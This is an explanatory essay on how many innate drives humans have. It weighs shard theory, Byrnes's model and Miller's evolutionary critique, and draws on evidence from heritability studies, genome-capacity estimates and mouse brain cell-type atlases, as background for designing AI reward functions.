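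He thinks animals need many signals because survival and reproduction come too late to learn from. An animal that waited for these results would already be dead or have failed to mate. So evolution provided rewards for intermediate steps, including some that are useful only later, like play and exploration. The steps vary between species. Young birds that depend on their parents need to follow them, beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks, and human babies need to pay attention to faces and voices.

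According to Marblestone, Byrnes's model has perhaps hundreds to thousands of these signals. Most aren't rewards. One might indicate that the animal is flinching and another that it is crying, and parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict these signals. So we can't infer the number of drives from this count of signals or from Byrnes's thousands of lines of code.

Marblestone's evidence includes the many cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and findings about particular animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, and each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. This shows that even a tiny brain can have several separate teaching signals, although 20 is far fewer than the thousands of rules this view proposes.

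The songbird evidence tells us more about how complicated one signal can be. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. But when the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Even a drive as simple to describe as copying an older bird's song needs a memory, a way to compare sounds and an exception for courtship.

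There is also evidence for a specific social drive in mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice are reunited. These circuits do roughly what the illustrative rule for company does. The finding makes an innate human need for company more plausible, but doesn't show that humans also have innate drives for fairness or loyalty. Marblestone himself says that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and that testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

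These examples also complicate Patel's remark that a reward function is one line of Python, since a single line can call much longer code. Later in the interview, Patel noticed that rules about spiders and rules about love would both have to connect to the steering subsystem's visual system, which seemed complicated. Marblestone agreed and said this was all the more reason to expect a lot of the genome to go into wiring that subsystem.

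### How this view differs from the first

Byrnes's rules are compatible with Turner's argument about access, since they respond to things like skittering shapes or an empty stomach rather than to learned concepts. Both views also expect most of an adult mind's content to come from learning.

Shard theory and Byrnes differ over how many drives a person needs, especially social ones. Shard theory's rewards for sugar and smiles don't clearly explain why the boy who visits Mrs Adeyemi should still want her to be well after she moves away. Byrnes would add social instincts underlying sympathy, loyalty, guilt and a sense of fairness, which would make the boy's concern less surprising. But he says that nobody yet knows how the brain implements any of the drives related to altruism, so for now he can list what needs explaining but can't give working rules for it.

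He does argue that social drives are separate from general intelligence. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and says they understood honour and justice well enough to answer questions about them but weren't motivated by either. If a capable learner needed only ordinary human experience to develop ordinary values, such people would be hard to explain, at least if they had fairly normal childhoods. They contrast with the blind people in Pope's argument, who have ordinary values despite lacking sight.

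However, proponents of a few crude rewards can say that sociopaths have a weaker version of one of them, such as the reward for smiles. The contrast suggests that innate rewards matter a great deal, but not that there are many. Byrnes also cites a patient called SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. Her case fits his argument less well, because he puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem. It shows that someone can be intelligent without the usual social feelings, but not that SM lacks an innate drive.

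If Byrnes is right that intelligence doesn't depend on social drives, AI developers could copy the brain's learning methods, add curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language, and get a very capable system that doesn't care about anyone. They would have to add social drives on purpose, and researchers have done little to work out how. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience.

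## The view that genes specify much of human motivation in detail

Critics from evolutionary psychology and behaviour genetics think the argument from a small genome underestimates how much of the mind is innate. Evolutionary psychologists usually start from behaviour, asking which problems our ancestors had to solve, such as choosing a mate or avoiding infection, and looking for motives that would have helped. Behaviour geneticists measure how closely genetic differences between people correlate with differences in what they do and want. Byrnes, Turner and Pope start instead from the brain's machinery and ask what genes could build.

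### Miller's critique of shard theory

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a long critique of shard theory in October 2022. He called it a relatively blank-slate theory, and didn't think its few innate rewards were much of a defence against that charge. He pointed out that even the strictest behaviourists of the 1920s to 1960s accepted that sugar is naturally rewarding.

Miller thought Turner's argument about access misunderstood evolution. Genetic variants build slightly different animals, and the variants that work better become more common, so evolution never has to find the concept of death in a finished brain and copy its location back into the genome. If genes could only build what they could first "scan", Miller argued, evolution couldn't have produced hearts, spines or retinas either. Nobody can follow all the steps by which genes build a finger, so our failure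 to see how they could build a fear of death proves very little.

Pope replied that he and Turner were describing a constraint on how genes influence values, much as chemistry constrains how a cell can work. Another commenter pointed out that Miller had answered a claim about development as if it were a claim about evolution. Evolution can favour people who avoid dying, but babies are born with a blink reflex and no fear of death in the abstract, so that fear must develop by a more complicated route. Turner agreed that evolution had shaped people to avoid danger and to care more about their own group. He denied only that genes can wire up a detector for the thought of death.

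The comparison with the heart doesn't refute this narrower claim, because a heart forms in the same place in everyone and its cells take on their roles without learning anything. Miller's other examples don't refute it either. He said that the extra eyes jumping spiders use to spot predators behind them build a fear of death into the body. But these eyes are detectors for a sensory pattern, and Turner never ruled out such detectors.

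Most of Miller's critique concerns heritability, the share (from 0 to 1) of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies that found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits. Heritability is about 0.40 for personality traits, and Miller thinks these have values at their core, since extraverts find company more rewarding and agreeable people care more about kindness. He interprets addictions and mental disorders similarly. In other animals, an analysis of 476 estimates found an average heritability of 0.24 for behaviours such as aggression, exploration and parenting.

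He also argued that shard theory gets the effect of age backwards. If genes only set up some crude rewards before birth and experience did the rest, he would expect heritability to fall as people grow up. For intelligence, it rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.8 in adulthood, and for helpful behaviour it rises between ages two and seven. Personality is an exception, as its heritability falls slightly. Some heritable values, such as how people treat their own children, can't appear until late in life.

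Finally, he pointed to genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many thousands of people for variants that are more common among those with a given trait. They have found variants associated with risk tolerance, impatience, antisocial behaviour, cannabis use and sexual orientation. When a commenter asked about political, religious and moral values, Miller agreed that there were no very good genome-wide studies of those yet. He expected researchers to produce them once they asked the right questions of people whose DNA they already had.

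### What studies of political and religious attitudes have found

The standard method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. If identical twins are more alike in their politics, the usual explanation is genetic. *Missing compared to what?*, a 2018 review of such research, describes an early study in which researchers combined Australian twins' answers to fifty questions into a conservatism score. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports that identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. It also gives heritability estimates for conservatism of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women from a very large study of Virginian twins and their relatives, and 0.56 from a study of twins who grew up apart.

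A later analysis of 12,000 twin pairs gave a lower figure, attributing 40% of the variation in political beliefs to genes, 18% to the environment that twins share, and 42% to everything else, including measurement error (reported in Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*). So Miller is right that political values are moderately heritable. But he also said that many values show little influence from the family, and for politics the shared environment seems to matter almost half as much as genes.

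Adoption studies support this correction. Adopted children don't inherit their adoptive parents' genes, so if they grow up to share those parents' views, upbringing is the likely reason. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over thirty. A Marginal Revolution blog post, *Your political views are not your own* (2021), quotes the main results. Both parents passed on most of the seven attitudes studied, by genetic and non-genetic routes. Genes had the largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while the home that parents provided had its largest effects on political orientation and belief in equality.

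There is less evidence about moral attitudes. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* cites research which found that altruism and trust are substantially heritable, and that altruism tends to become more heritable with age. It also cites a large study of how anxious or distant adults are in close relationships, which found heritabilities of 0.45 and 0.39 and no effect of the shared environment. These traits are close to the values that matter most here, such as concern for a friend, although an altruism score doesn't show whom someone cares about or why.

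*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a study of twins aged 9 to 75 that found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before the age of twenty and clear signs afterwards. Miller would count this against shard theory. But *Great minds think different* suggests that political heritability grows when young adults leave home because they can then look for surroundings that suit their inherited inclinations. Byrnes gave Miller much the same answer. Suppose Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she never hears any in her sheltered childhood. She can't become an authoritarian until she meets people who argue for those ideas. Byrnes also expects the innate rewards themselves to change with age, as sex drive does at puberty. So a rise in heritability fits a theory in which simple drives slowly lead people towards different lives, and doesn't require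 detailed political instincts that switch on at twenty.

Twin estimates of political heritability could be too low or too high. Discover magazine quotes a review which found that long-term partners' political views correlate at 0.65 to 0.71, more than almost any other psychological trait. When similar people have children together, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, which narrows the genetic gap between fraternal and identical twins and leads researchers to underestimate the influence of genes. But studies that measure DNA directly usually find much less genetic influence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* gives typical figures of 50 per cent or more from twin studies and 10 to 20 per cent from DNA, and says that researchers still disagree about why.

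Byrnes gives his own explanation in a post called *Heritability*. For height, and probably IQ, he thinks the DNA studies are too small or miss rare variants. For adult personality and mental health, where the gap is much larger, he thinks genes mostly combine in non-additive ways. If he is right, Miller's twin figures are roughly correct, although nobody can yet recover them by adding up the effects of single variants. *On the big list of causes*, a 2023 commentary, draws the opposite conclusion, that the move from twin studies to DNA studies has reduced estimates of true genetic causation.

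DNA can also predict behaviour without causing it. *Heritability and Its Estimation, Especially in Humans* (2012) describes how this could happen. Families pass on their traditions, and people mostly marry within their own group, so each group ends up with its own customs and its own common genetic variants, which then predict the customs.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing people within the same family. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. If it predicts differences between strangers much better than differences between siblings, part of its predictive power comes from differences between families and social groups. Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for eight outcomes in *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*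 reports that the family-level component is largest for cognitive and educational traits.

An adoption study shows how large it can be. *Comparison of Adopted and Nonadopted Individuals Reveals Gene–Environment Interplay for Education* used data from the UK Biobank, a large research database. A polygenic score for education explained 7.4 per cent of the variation in years of schooling among people who grew up with their biological parents, but only 3.7 per cent among adoptees. A score for height worked about equally well in both groups. The likely reason is that parents with high polygenic scores for education also provide homes that keep children in school, and adoptees don't grow up in their biological parents' homes.

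Edwards and colleagues tested whether intelligence affects political beliefs, using over 300 adoptive and biological families from the same Minnesota research project as Willoughby and colleagues. They used a polygenic score for cognitive performance and another for education, which researchers had derived from a much larger sample. Each child's score is the average of the parents' scores plus a random deviation, because chance decides which variants a child inherits. So if the score still predicts a child's politics after accounting for the parents' scores, neither upbringing nor social background can explain the link.

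A child whose education score was one standard deviation higher was still about 0.18 standard deviations further to the left, and the figure was 0.19 after accounting for the parents. The effect on economic views was no longer statistically significant. The link with measured IQ shrank from 0.35 to 0.26 when the researchers compared siblings with each other. This is good evidence that genetic differences have some causal effect on political views, but the effect in this study is small, since a coefficient of 0.18 corresponds to only about 3 per cent of the variation. The researchers also warn that their significant results for the cognitive score probably exaggerate its effect because the sample was small.

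### The case for many evaluators

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued for many innate drives without appealing to heritability. A learner can find out from experience what leads to what, but it can't learn from experience alone which results are good, so it needs some way to evaluate them. Tooby and Cosmides argued that no single evaluator would be enough, because success means something different when choosing a meal, a mate or an ally, and nothing an animal can sense tracks reproductive success in all three. They concluded that evolution must have produced motivational systems specific to particular kinds of problem.

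Sexual avoidance between siblings is a good example. Children born to two siblings have a much higher risk of genetic disease, but a teenager can't learn this by trial and error. An innate evaluator could reduce sexual interest in anyone a person lived with for many years of childhood.

This rules out a learner with no innate rewards and makes a single reward seem unlikely, but it doesn't establish how many evaluators humans need. Cannell would say that a general drive for empowerment covers most of the problems on such a list, with sex as an exception. An evaluator also doesn't have to represent the problem it solves. The evaluator for siblings could depend on years of living together, without any concept of kinship, so Turner could accept it. A long list of such evaluators would resemble Byrnes's thousands of rules.

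Tooby and Cosmides also answered the argument from genome size, saying that a genome can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Genes don't need to describe gravity or the movement of solid objects to build a brain that understands them, because every child grows up around falling objects. Miller compared this to the lungs, which need air of the right composition and pressure to grow properly. We wouldn't say that lungs learn their structure from the air, and he thinks "learning" can be just as misleading for motives that develop in nearly everyone.

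A short genetic specification can lead to detailed and very similar motives in almost all adults if their surroundings are similar enough, so the genomic bottleneck doesn't limit how detailed typical human motives can be. But this explanation also supports the view that the innate part is short, since the environment supplies much of the detail. Anyone who wants to reproduce those motives elsewhere needs to know which parts came from the genome and which from an ordinary childhood.

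Miller also expects evolution to have shaped learning itself for particular problems. Animals readily learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours later, although such a long delay would usually keep them from making the connection. The evidence is weaker for human fears. If people had an innate readiness to fear things like snakes, they should learn that fear faster than a fear of harmless objects, or lose it more slowly. A research review quoted in *Heritability* says that experiments have rarely found faster learning. Most of the studies that found slower loss of fear came from a single laboratory, and a large majority of studies found no difference. This doesn't rule out an innate flinch at the sight of a snake, but it is a reason not to assume a special mechanism wherever one would have been useful.

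### Why a heritable value need not be innate

Even a perfect estimate of heritability wouldn't tell us how much innate content a value has. Heritability is a fraction:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Heritability is the share of the variance among people that comes from genetic differences, so whatever everyone has in common contributes nothing to it. Genes build two feet on nearly every human body, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people who have lost a foot lost it through an accident or illness. In the same way, an aversion to pain could be entirely innate and have a heritability near zero if the remaining differences came from people's experiences. Low heritability of a value is therefore no evidence against Miller's view of human nature, and high heritability is not direct evidence for it.

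Turner replied to the evidence on heritability that mathematical ability is heritable too, even though nobody thinks evolution encoded algebra in the genome, since our ancestors had no use for it. Genes could affect mathematical ability by changing how well people learn in the parts of the brain that usually end up doing mathematics, or how neurons there first connect. Turner expects heritable biases to have similar explanations. The general settings that Cannell thinks people inherit, such as the strength of curiosity, would work in the same way.

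Suppose every child in a town attends a chess club for ten years. No child is born caring about chess, and no gene is specific to it. But genes affect how rewarding a child finds solving puzzles of any kind, so some children come to love chess more than others. At eighteen, their love of chess has an average of 10 and a variance of 10, on a scale where zero means no interest. Of that variance, 6 comes from the inherited love of puzzles, 1 from the home, and 3 from individual luck, such as finding a good opponent.

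Identical twins share all of the first two sources, so their scores correlate at (6 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.70. Fraternal twins share half of the genetic part and all of the home, so their scores correlate at (3 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.40. The usual shortcut for estimating heritability, which Clearer Thinking calls Falconer's formula, doubles the difference between the two correlations, giving 2 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.60. So love of chess is 60 per cent heritable in this town, although every child had to learn it.

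Now suppose a coin toss decides which families may play chess, and children in the other families never see a board and score zero. The variance rises to 30. Differences among the players contribute 5 of this, half as much as before because only half the children play, and the gap between players and non-players contributes 25. Twins grow up in the same family, so either both play or neither does, and both kinds of twins become very similar in their scores.

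| | Every family plays | Half the families play |
|---|---|---|
| Average love of chess | 10 | 5 |
| Total variance | 10 | 30 |
| Correlation between identical twins | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Correlation between fraternal twins | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Estimated heritability | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The heritability falls from 0.60 to 0.10 even though nobody's genes have changed. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer describes heritability as a property of a trait in a particular population. Twin studies of politics mostly compare people within one country, so they miss any influence that a national culture has on everyone in it. The shared environment in these studies covers only differences between homes.

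### What Miller's evidence still shows

Miller could accept the chess example and still say that genes influenced the children's values. On his view, a child with a stronger inherited love of puzzles ended up loving chess more, and different genes would have led to a different adult. His evidence is strong evidence against the view that genes stop mattering once they have set up the same crude rewards in everyone, but Pope and Turner also reject that view. Turner saw no reason why reward circuits couldn't differ between people or change over a lifetime, and neither disputes that values are partly heritable.

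The word "setting" can also obscure how much the genome specifies. How fast someone learns is a general setting, but how much they enjoy company is the strength of one particular drive. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*, a study of German twins and their families, found that genetic differences accounted for up to almost half of the variation in some kinds of political involvement. This suggests that people may inherit different strengths of a motive to join organised groups and influence their community, although personality might explain the result instead. If people do inherit such a motive, the genome encodes a fairly specific social drive.

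Miller suggested that personality might be central to how genes affect values, but this looks doubtful for politics. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports that most correlations between personality and political attitudes are small or not significant. The largest correlations for the five standard personality traits are typically between 0.2 and 0.3, which corresponds to less than a tenth of the variation. So if inherited settings explain why political attitudes are heritable, they must include more than the standard personality traits.

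Intelligence may be one of them. In the study by Edwards and colleagues, the coefficient of the education score fell from 0.19 to 0.12 when the researchers accounted for people's own schooling and income, and to 0.09 when they also accounted for IQ. We would expect roughly this pattern if the variants mostly affected how people learn and how far they get in life, which in turn shaped their politics. But the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers had picked the variants for their links with education. Other variants might affect politics more specifically.

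To separate the two readings, researchers would need to find variants that predict a value among siblings, then test what those variants predict in a very different culture. If variants that predict religiousness in Minnesota work by making people enjoy group activities or accept what their elders say, then in a country with little religion they should predict some other commitment, such as loyalty to a political party. If they affect something more closely tied to religion, they should predict an interest in gods or rituals in both places and have little effect on party loyalty.

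The second result would favour Miller, but it would still concern differences between people. To show that everyone inherits a specific motive of this kind, researchers would also have to trace the variants to a circuit and show that the circuit responds to a particular cue before the person could have learned about it. This will be difficult for most values because, as Miller notes, thousands of variants contribute to a typical trait and each has a very small effect.

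## How much room the genome leaves for drives

Miller's and Byrnes's views both require the genome to hold a lot of specific information about motivation. If it had no room for that, humans could have only a few crude rewards, whatever the other evidence suggested. To estimate roughly how much room there is, we can take the genome's 775 megabytes, subtract the DNA that probably has nothing to do with drives, and convert the rest into lines of code.

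A line like "if the stomach is empty, add 3 to need" takes up about 40 bytes as plain text, which is as much as 160 base pairs of DNA can hold. The whole genome has room for about 19 million such lines. If drives used only 1 per cent of it, there would be room for about 190,000.

### The functional tenth

Most human DNA seems to do nothing useful. Biologists estimate the useful share by looking for constrained DNA, where natural selection tends to remove mutations because they do harm. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes how researchers compared 240 mammal species to find DNA that has changed unusually little. They estimated that at least 11.6 per cent of the human genome, or 332 million bases, is constrained, although they could identify only about a third of these bases individually.

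Other methods give similar results. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for stretches with unusually few insertions and deletions. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, studied genetic differences between living people, since harmful mutations tend to stay rare. After correcting for a likely bias, they estimated that 7.7 per cent of mutations in noncoding DNA are harmful. Protein-coding DNA adds about another 1 per cent. These methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is reassuring.

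The ENCODE project, which catalogued biochemical activity across the genome, gave a much higher figure of about 80 per cent, counting all DNA that was active in at least one of its tests. Critics object that such activity can be noise or an experimental artefact (*Genomic indicators of gene function*, 2026). Newer data support the critics. Ponting reports that 88 per cent of 15.6 million sites where gene-regulating proteins attach to DNA are not conserved. Di and colleagues found that about 91 per cent of mutations in active enhancers, which help to switch genes on, have practically no effect on survival or reproduction.

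A tenth of the genome is 77.5 megabytes, or 1.9 million lines, and 1 per cent of that is about 19,000 lines. The choice of estimate doesn't change that number much. The figure from Rands and colleagues would give drives 16,000 lines, and the one from the 240 mammals would give them 21,000. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found constrained stretches covering 5.1 per cent of the genome, which would leave about 10,000. Only the ENCODE figure gives a very different answer, about 155,000.

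All these numbers come from counting the full two bits for every functional base. The real amount is probably lower, because many positions can work with more than one letter.

### The share that shapes the brain

Much of this functional DNA keeps cells alive, whatever organ they belong to. When Patel asked how many megabases go into wiring the brain, Marblestone said he didn't know, but pointed out that humans have a lot in common with yeast because so much of the genome goes into "having a cell at all".

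Counts of active genes allow a rough guess at how much room the genome leaves for drives. *The housekeeping proteome*, a page of the Human Protein Atlas, lists 8,776 protein-coding genes that are active in every tissue analysed, or about 44 per cent of the total. *The human brain proteome*, another page of the atlas, reports that 15,331 of 20,162 genes are active in the brain. About 6,600 genes, a third of the total, are therefore active in the brain but not in every tissue.

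A stricter count includes only genes that are especially active in particular brain regions, since these might help build specialised circuits. The atlas lists 1,064 of them, about 6 per cent of the genes it could classify this way.

The table assumes that each group of genes accounts for a proportional share of the functional DNA.

| DNA counted | Size | Lines of code | Lines if drives use 1 per cent |
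|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 775 MB | 19 million | 190,000 |
| Functional tenth | 77.5 MB | 1.9 million | 19,000 |
| Functional, without genes active in every tissue | 44 MB | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| As above, and active in the brain | 25 MB | 630,000 | 6,300 |
| Functional, only genes especially active in some brain regions | 4.6 MB | 120,000 | 1,200 |

The lower rows are much less reliable than the upper ones. Most functional DNA regulates genes rather than coding for proteins, and biologists often don't know which genes a given stretch regulates. Definitions of "housekeeping" genes, the ones every cell needs, also vary in strictness, according to the Human Protein Atlas.

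The 1 per cent allotted to drives is arbitrary, and it is a stricter limit further down the table, because one might expect genes that distinguish one brain region from another to hold much of the information about innate circuits. If drives used 10 per cent of the last row instead, they would have about 12,000 lines.

### What the limit excludes and what it permits

Byrnes thought it would take millions or billions of lines to describe everything an adult likes and wants. A billion lines would fill 40 gigabytes, about fifty times the size of the genome. A million lines would fill 40 megabytes, which would fit in the tenth of the genome that is functional, but not in the 25 megabytes for genes active in the brain but not throughout the body. The list would also have to cover every friend a child might make, not just Nora. So the genome is too small to hold a separate entry for each adult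 value.

Under fairly cautious assumptions, the genome has room for tens of thousands of simple rules. The four drives sketched earlier took thirty lines in total, so 19,000 lines would hold about 2,500 drives of similar length. If a realistic drive took fifty lines, there would be room for 380.

The most likely reason for the conversion to fail is that a circuit may take much more information to build than its rule takes to write down, as with the rule about faces. Suppose humans have 5,000 lines of rules, which would fill 200 kilobytes as text. If building the circuits took ten times as much information, it would take 2 megabytes, which would still leave plenty of room. If it took a hundred times as much, it would take 20 of the 25 megabytes in the table's fourth row, leaving little for the rest of the brain.

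The genome's size could seriously constrain Byrnes's view if wiring each type of cell takes a very large number of bits. Without evidence that it does, the genome's size gives little reason to prefer ten drives to several hundred.

### Whether DNA can be counted in lines of code

Some biologists would reject the conversion altogether. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue that the genome is neither a blueprint nor a program. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a finger the way each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building. A program suggests explicit instructions that run in order, which the genome doesn't contain.

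The genome has been compared to part of an autoencoder, a kind of artificial network. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses squeezes each picture through a narrow middle layer, then expands the result back into a picture. The middle layer can't store every detail, so training leaves it with a summary of what horses have in common. In the analogy, evolution does the squeezing, the genome is the middle layer, and the growing embryo does the expanding. Unlike the artificial network, the embryo has to build the machinery for expanding as it grows.

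Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (June 2026) makes a similar argument based on gene regulation. Humans have hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions. One enhancer can influence several genes, and several enhancers can influence one gene. Most enhancers respond only to a particular combination of proteins, and the same protein can switch a gene on in one kind of cell and suppress it in another. Because of these interactions, nobody could read through the DNA and find a single stretch that codes for hunger.

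This is a good reason not to take "19,000 lines" literally. Whether it also creates more room for drives is less obvious.

Reuse saves space because the same gene can help build both the heart and a circuit for fear, much as two parts of a program can call the same function. The lower rows of the table may therefore subtract too much, since genes that every cell uses can also help build drives.

So much sharing need not stop evolution from changing one drive without disturbing everything else. Mitchell and Cheney point out that breeders can change one trait without shifting the average of the others by selecting for combinations of variants, even though the individual variants affect many traits. Similarly, researchers can change age and facial hair separately in artificial networks that generate faces, although no single internal variable controls either.

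Combinations let a small set of proteins label many situations. With 100 regulatory proteins, there are 161,700 groups of three, and a different enhancer could respond to each. But picking out one of these groups takes about 17 bits, and the genome has to store that choice for every enhancer that uses it. So combinations let the genome refer to many kinds of cell with few proteins, but they don't increase the number of choices it can store.

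Much of development also depends on the cell and its physics. Mitchell and Cheney note that genes don't need to encode how proteins fold or membranes stretch. Suppose only ten bits of the genome affected drives. The embryo might turn them into something very elaborate, just as freezing water forms a snowflake without instructions. But ten bits have only 1,024 possible settings, so evolution could choose among at most 1,024 sets of drives. The genome's capacity limits how many details evolution could set independently, but the resulting drives can have far more details than that.

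The egg contains proteins and chemical marks on the DNA that affect how development begins, but Mitchell and Cheney argue that the previous generation's genome directs these too, so they aren't a separate source of information. Physics works the same way in mice and humans, so it can't by itself explain why they want different things. Diet, microbes and culture, which Quanta Magazine also mentions, do add information to the adult, but mostly through the environment a person grows up in.

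So the objection makes the limit harder to state but doesn't loosen it. Mitchell and Cheney themselves call the genome an information bottleneck. Its usable capacity may even be lower than its number of bits. They describe development as noisy and tolerant of many changes to the DNA, and a code that keeps working despite errors usually needs some redundancy.

The objection matters more to anyone who wants to copy human drives into a computer. A computer doesn't grow from an embryo, so a programmer would have to write out whatever the cells and their physics supply during development. The resulting program could be longer than the DNA that specifies the drives.

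Shuvaev and colleagues also compressed a simulated cheetah's control network 4.9-fold, and the cheetah then ran well without further training. This result is better evidence about innate skill than about goals, because the researchers supplied the reward for running forward and compressed only the network trained to earn it.

### What has changed since humans split from chimpanzees

The limit is tighter for drives that only humans have. Humans inherited most of their genome from ancestors they share with chimpanzees, so any uniquely human drive has to come from the part that has changed since.

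Marblestone told Patel that "a tiny number of genes" accounts for the differences between humans and chimpanzees, including differences in social instincts. He didn't give a figure, and gene counts can be misleading. Mice and humans behave very differently, yet *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that they have about the same number of genes, and that genes for the structure of the brain and its synapses have changed less than genes for other parts of the body.

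Regulatory DNA probably explains much of this. Rands and colleagues estimate that 8.2 per cent of the human genome is functional today, but only 2.2 per cent has remained functional in both humans and mice since their lineages separated. Protein-coding DNA has been very stable, so most of the turnover is in noncoding DNA and wouldn't show up in a list of shared genes.

The number of changed letters is a better guide. Human and chimpanzee genomes are usually said to differ in about 1 per cent of letters where they line up. If half of these changes happened on the human side, and functional DNA changed as fast as the rest, about 1.5 million functional letters would be new in humans. Recording which letters changed, and what they changed to, would take about 2 megabytes, or 50,000 lines. If 1 per cent of that concerned drives, it would be about 500 lines, compared with 19,000 lines for 1 per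 cent of the whole functional tenth.

This estimate leaves out inserted, deleted and duplicated stretches, which would raise the total. But other factors probably make it too high. Selection removes many changes to functional DNA, some of the remaining changes have no effect, and evolution has had only a few million years to favour useful ones.

Even 500 lines could describe dozens of short new drives. But if humans have thousands of lines in total, chimpanzees should share most of them. This makes it hard to defend a long list of complicated motives that evolved only in humans, such as separate innate drives for religion, law and art. Innate drives for hunger, play, attachment or status are much easier to defend, because they could all be older than our species.

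We also can't infer from the limit how different human behaviour can be from other animals'. Marblestone thinks evolution enlarged a cortex much like a mouse's, a change that takes few new genetic instructions, and may also have adjusted some rewards. A slightly stronger reward for other people's attention might need only a small genetic change, but it could affect what a child learns every day for years.

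## What cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem show

The genome has room for ten innate drives or several hundred, so we can't infer from its size how complicated they are. The brain's cell types might be a better clue. If evolution built many specific drives into the hypothalamus and brainstem, these regions should need many kinds of neurons, while a region that mostly learns could repeat a few kinds many times. Since 2023, researchers have had maps detailed enough to check this. The maps show such a difference between regions, but inferring the number of drives from the number of cell types is much harder.

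### How researchers sort neurons into types

Nearly every cell in a mouse carries the same DNA, but each uses only some of its genes. It copies those genes into RNA, so a neuron's RNA shows which genes are active. In single-cell RNA sequencing, researchers break up a piece of brain tissue, isolate individual cells or their nuclei, and count the RNA molecules from each gene in each one. Software then groups cells with similar counts, and these groups are the cell types in recent atlases.

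Breaking up the tissue loses each cell's location, so researchers also measure RNA in thin slices of brain. In an early example, described in Harvard Gazette's *Key region of brain examined through cellular atlas* (2018), Catherine Dulac and Xiaowei Zhuang used sequencing to catalogue cells in the hypothalamus and obtain a genetic signature for each type. They combined this with MERFISH, an imaging method that shows where cells with each signature lie. Dulac said at the time that nobody knew how the hypothalamus was organised, although it controls thirst, feeding, sleep, parenting and reproduction.

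The software also needs a rule for when to stop splitting groups. Suppose 1,000 neurons all release the same hunger signal, 400 of them also respond to a hormone from fat cells, and half of those 400 have an unusual ion channel. We could count these neurons as one type, two types or three, and the data don't determine which number to use.

### What the atlases found

Three large atlases of the mouse brain came out together in December 2023. For the first, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sequenced about 7 million cells, roughly 5 per cent of the cells in a mouse brain, and kept about 4 million after quality checks. They sorted these into 5,322 groups, 98 per cent of them neuronal, and mapped where the groups were in 59 slices of a mouse brain.

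Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, sequenced 4.4 million nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They kept splitting the nuclei into smaller groups until further splits no longer produced groups that differed by at least three marker genes, and ended up with 4,998 groups. They estimated that they had found about 90 per cent of all cell types in the mouse brain.

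The third atlas relied mainly on imaging. In its earlier preprint, *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) measured more than 1,100 genes in about 8 million cells and also distinguished over 5,000 groups. This result isn't fully independent, because the first and third teams shared data and some members.

Researchers have also started cataloging cell types in the human brain. The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed in trove of new datasets* reported on 21 papers published in October 2023, including a whole-brain survey by Kimberly Siletti and colleagues. The effort described more than 3,000 cell types, according to Popular Science's *New human brain atlas is the most detailed one we’ve seen yet*.

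| Atlas | Finest groups | Broader groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, Yao and colleagues | 5,322 | 1,201, 338 or 34 |
| Mouse, Langlieb and colleagues | 4,998 | 223 (neurons only) |
| Mouse, Zhang and colleagues | over 5,000 | about 300 |
| Human, several teams | over 3,000 | |

Surveys have found more cell types in mice than in people, more likely because the human survey is less complete than because mice have more drives. Ed Lein, who led five of the human studies, called the human atlas a first draft and expected future surveys to find more types, Zimmer (2023) reported in the New York Times. Lein's teams had sampled only a tiny fraction of the brain's estimated 170 billion cells.

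The differences between regions are more informative than the totals. Langlieb and colleagues divided the mouse brain into many small structures and counted how many cell types it took to account for 95 per cent of the mapped locations in each. The midbrain was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which make up the rest of the brainstem. Yao and colleagues also found fewer types of neuron in the upper part of the brain than in the lower part.

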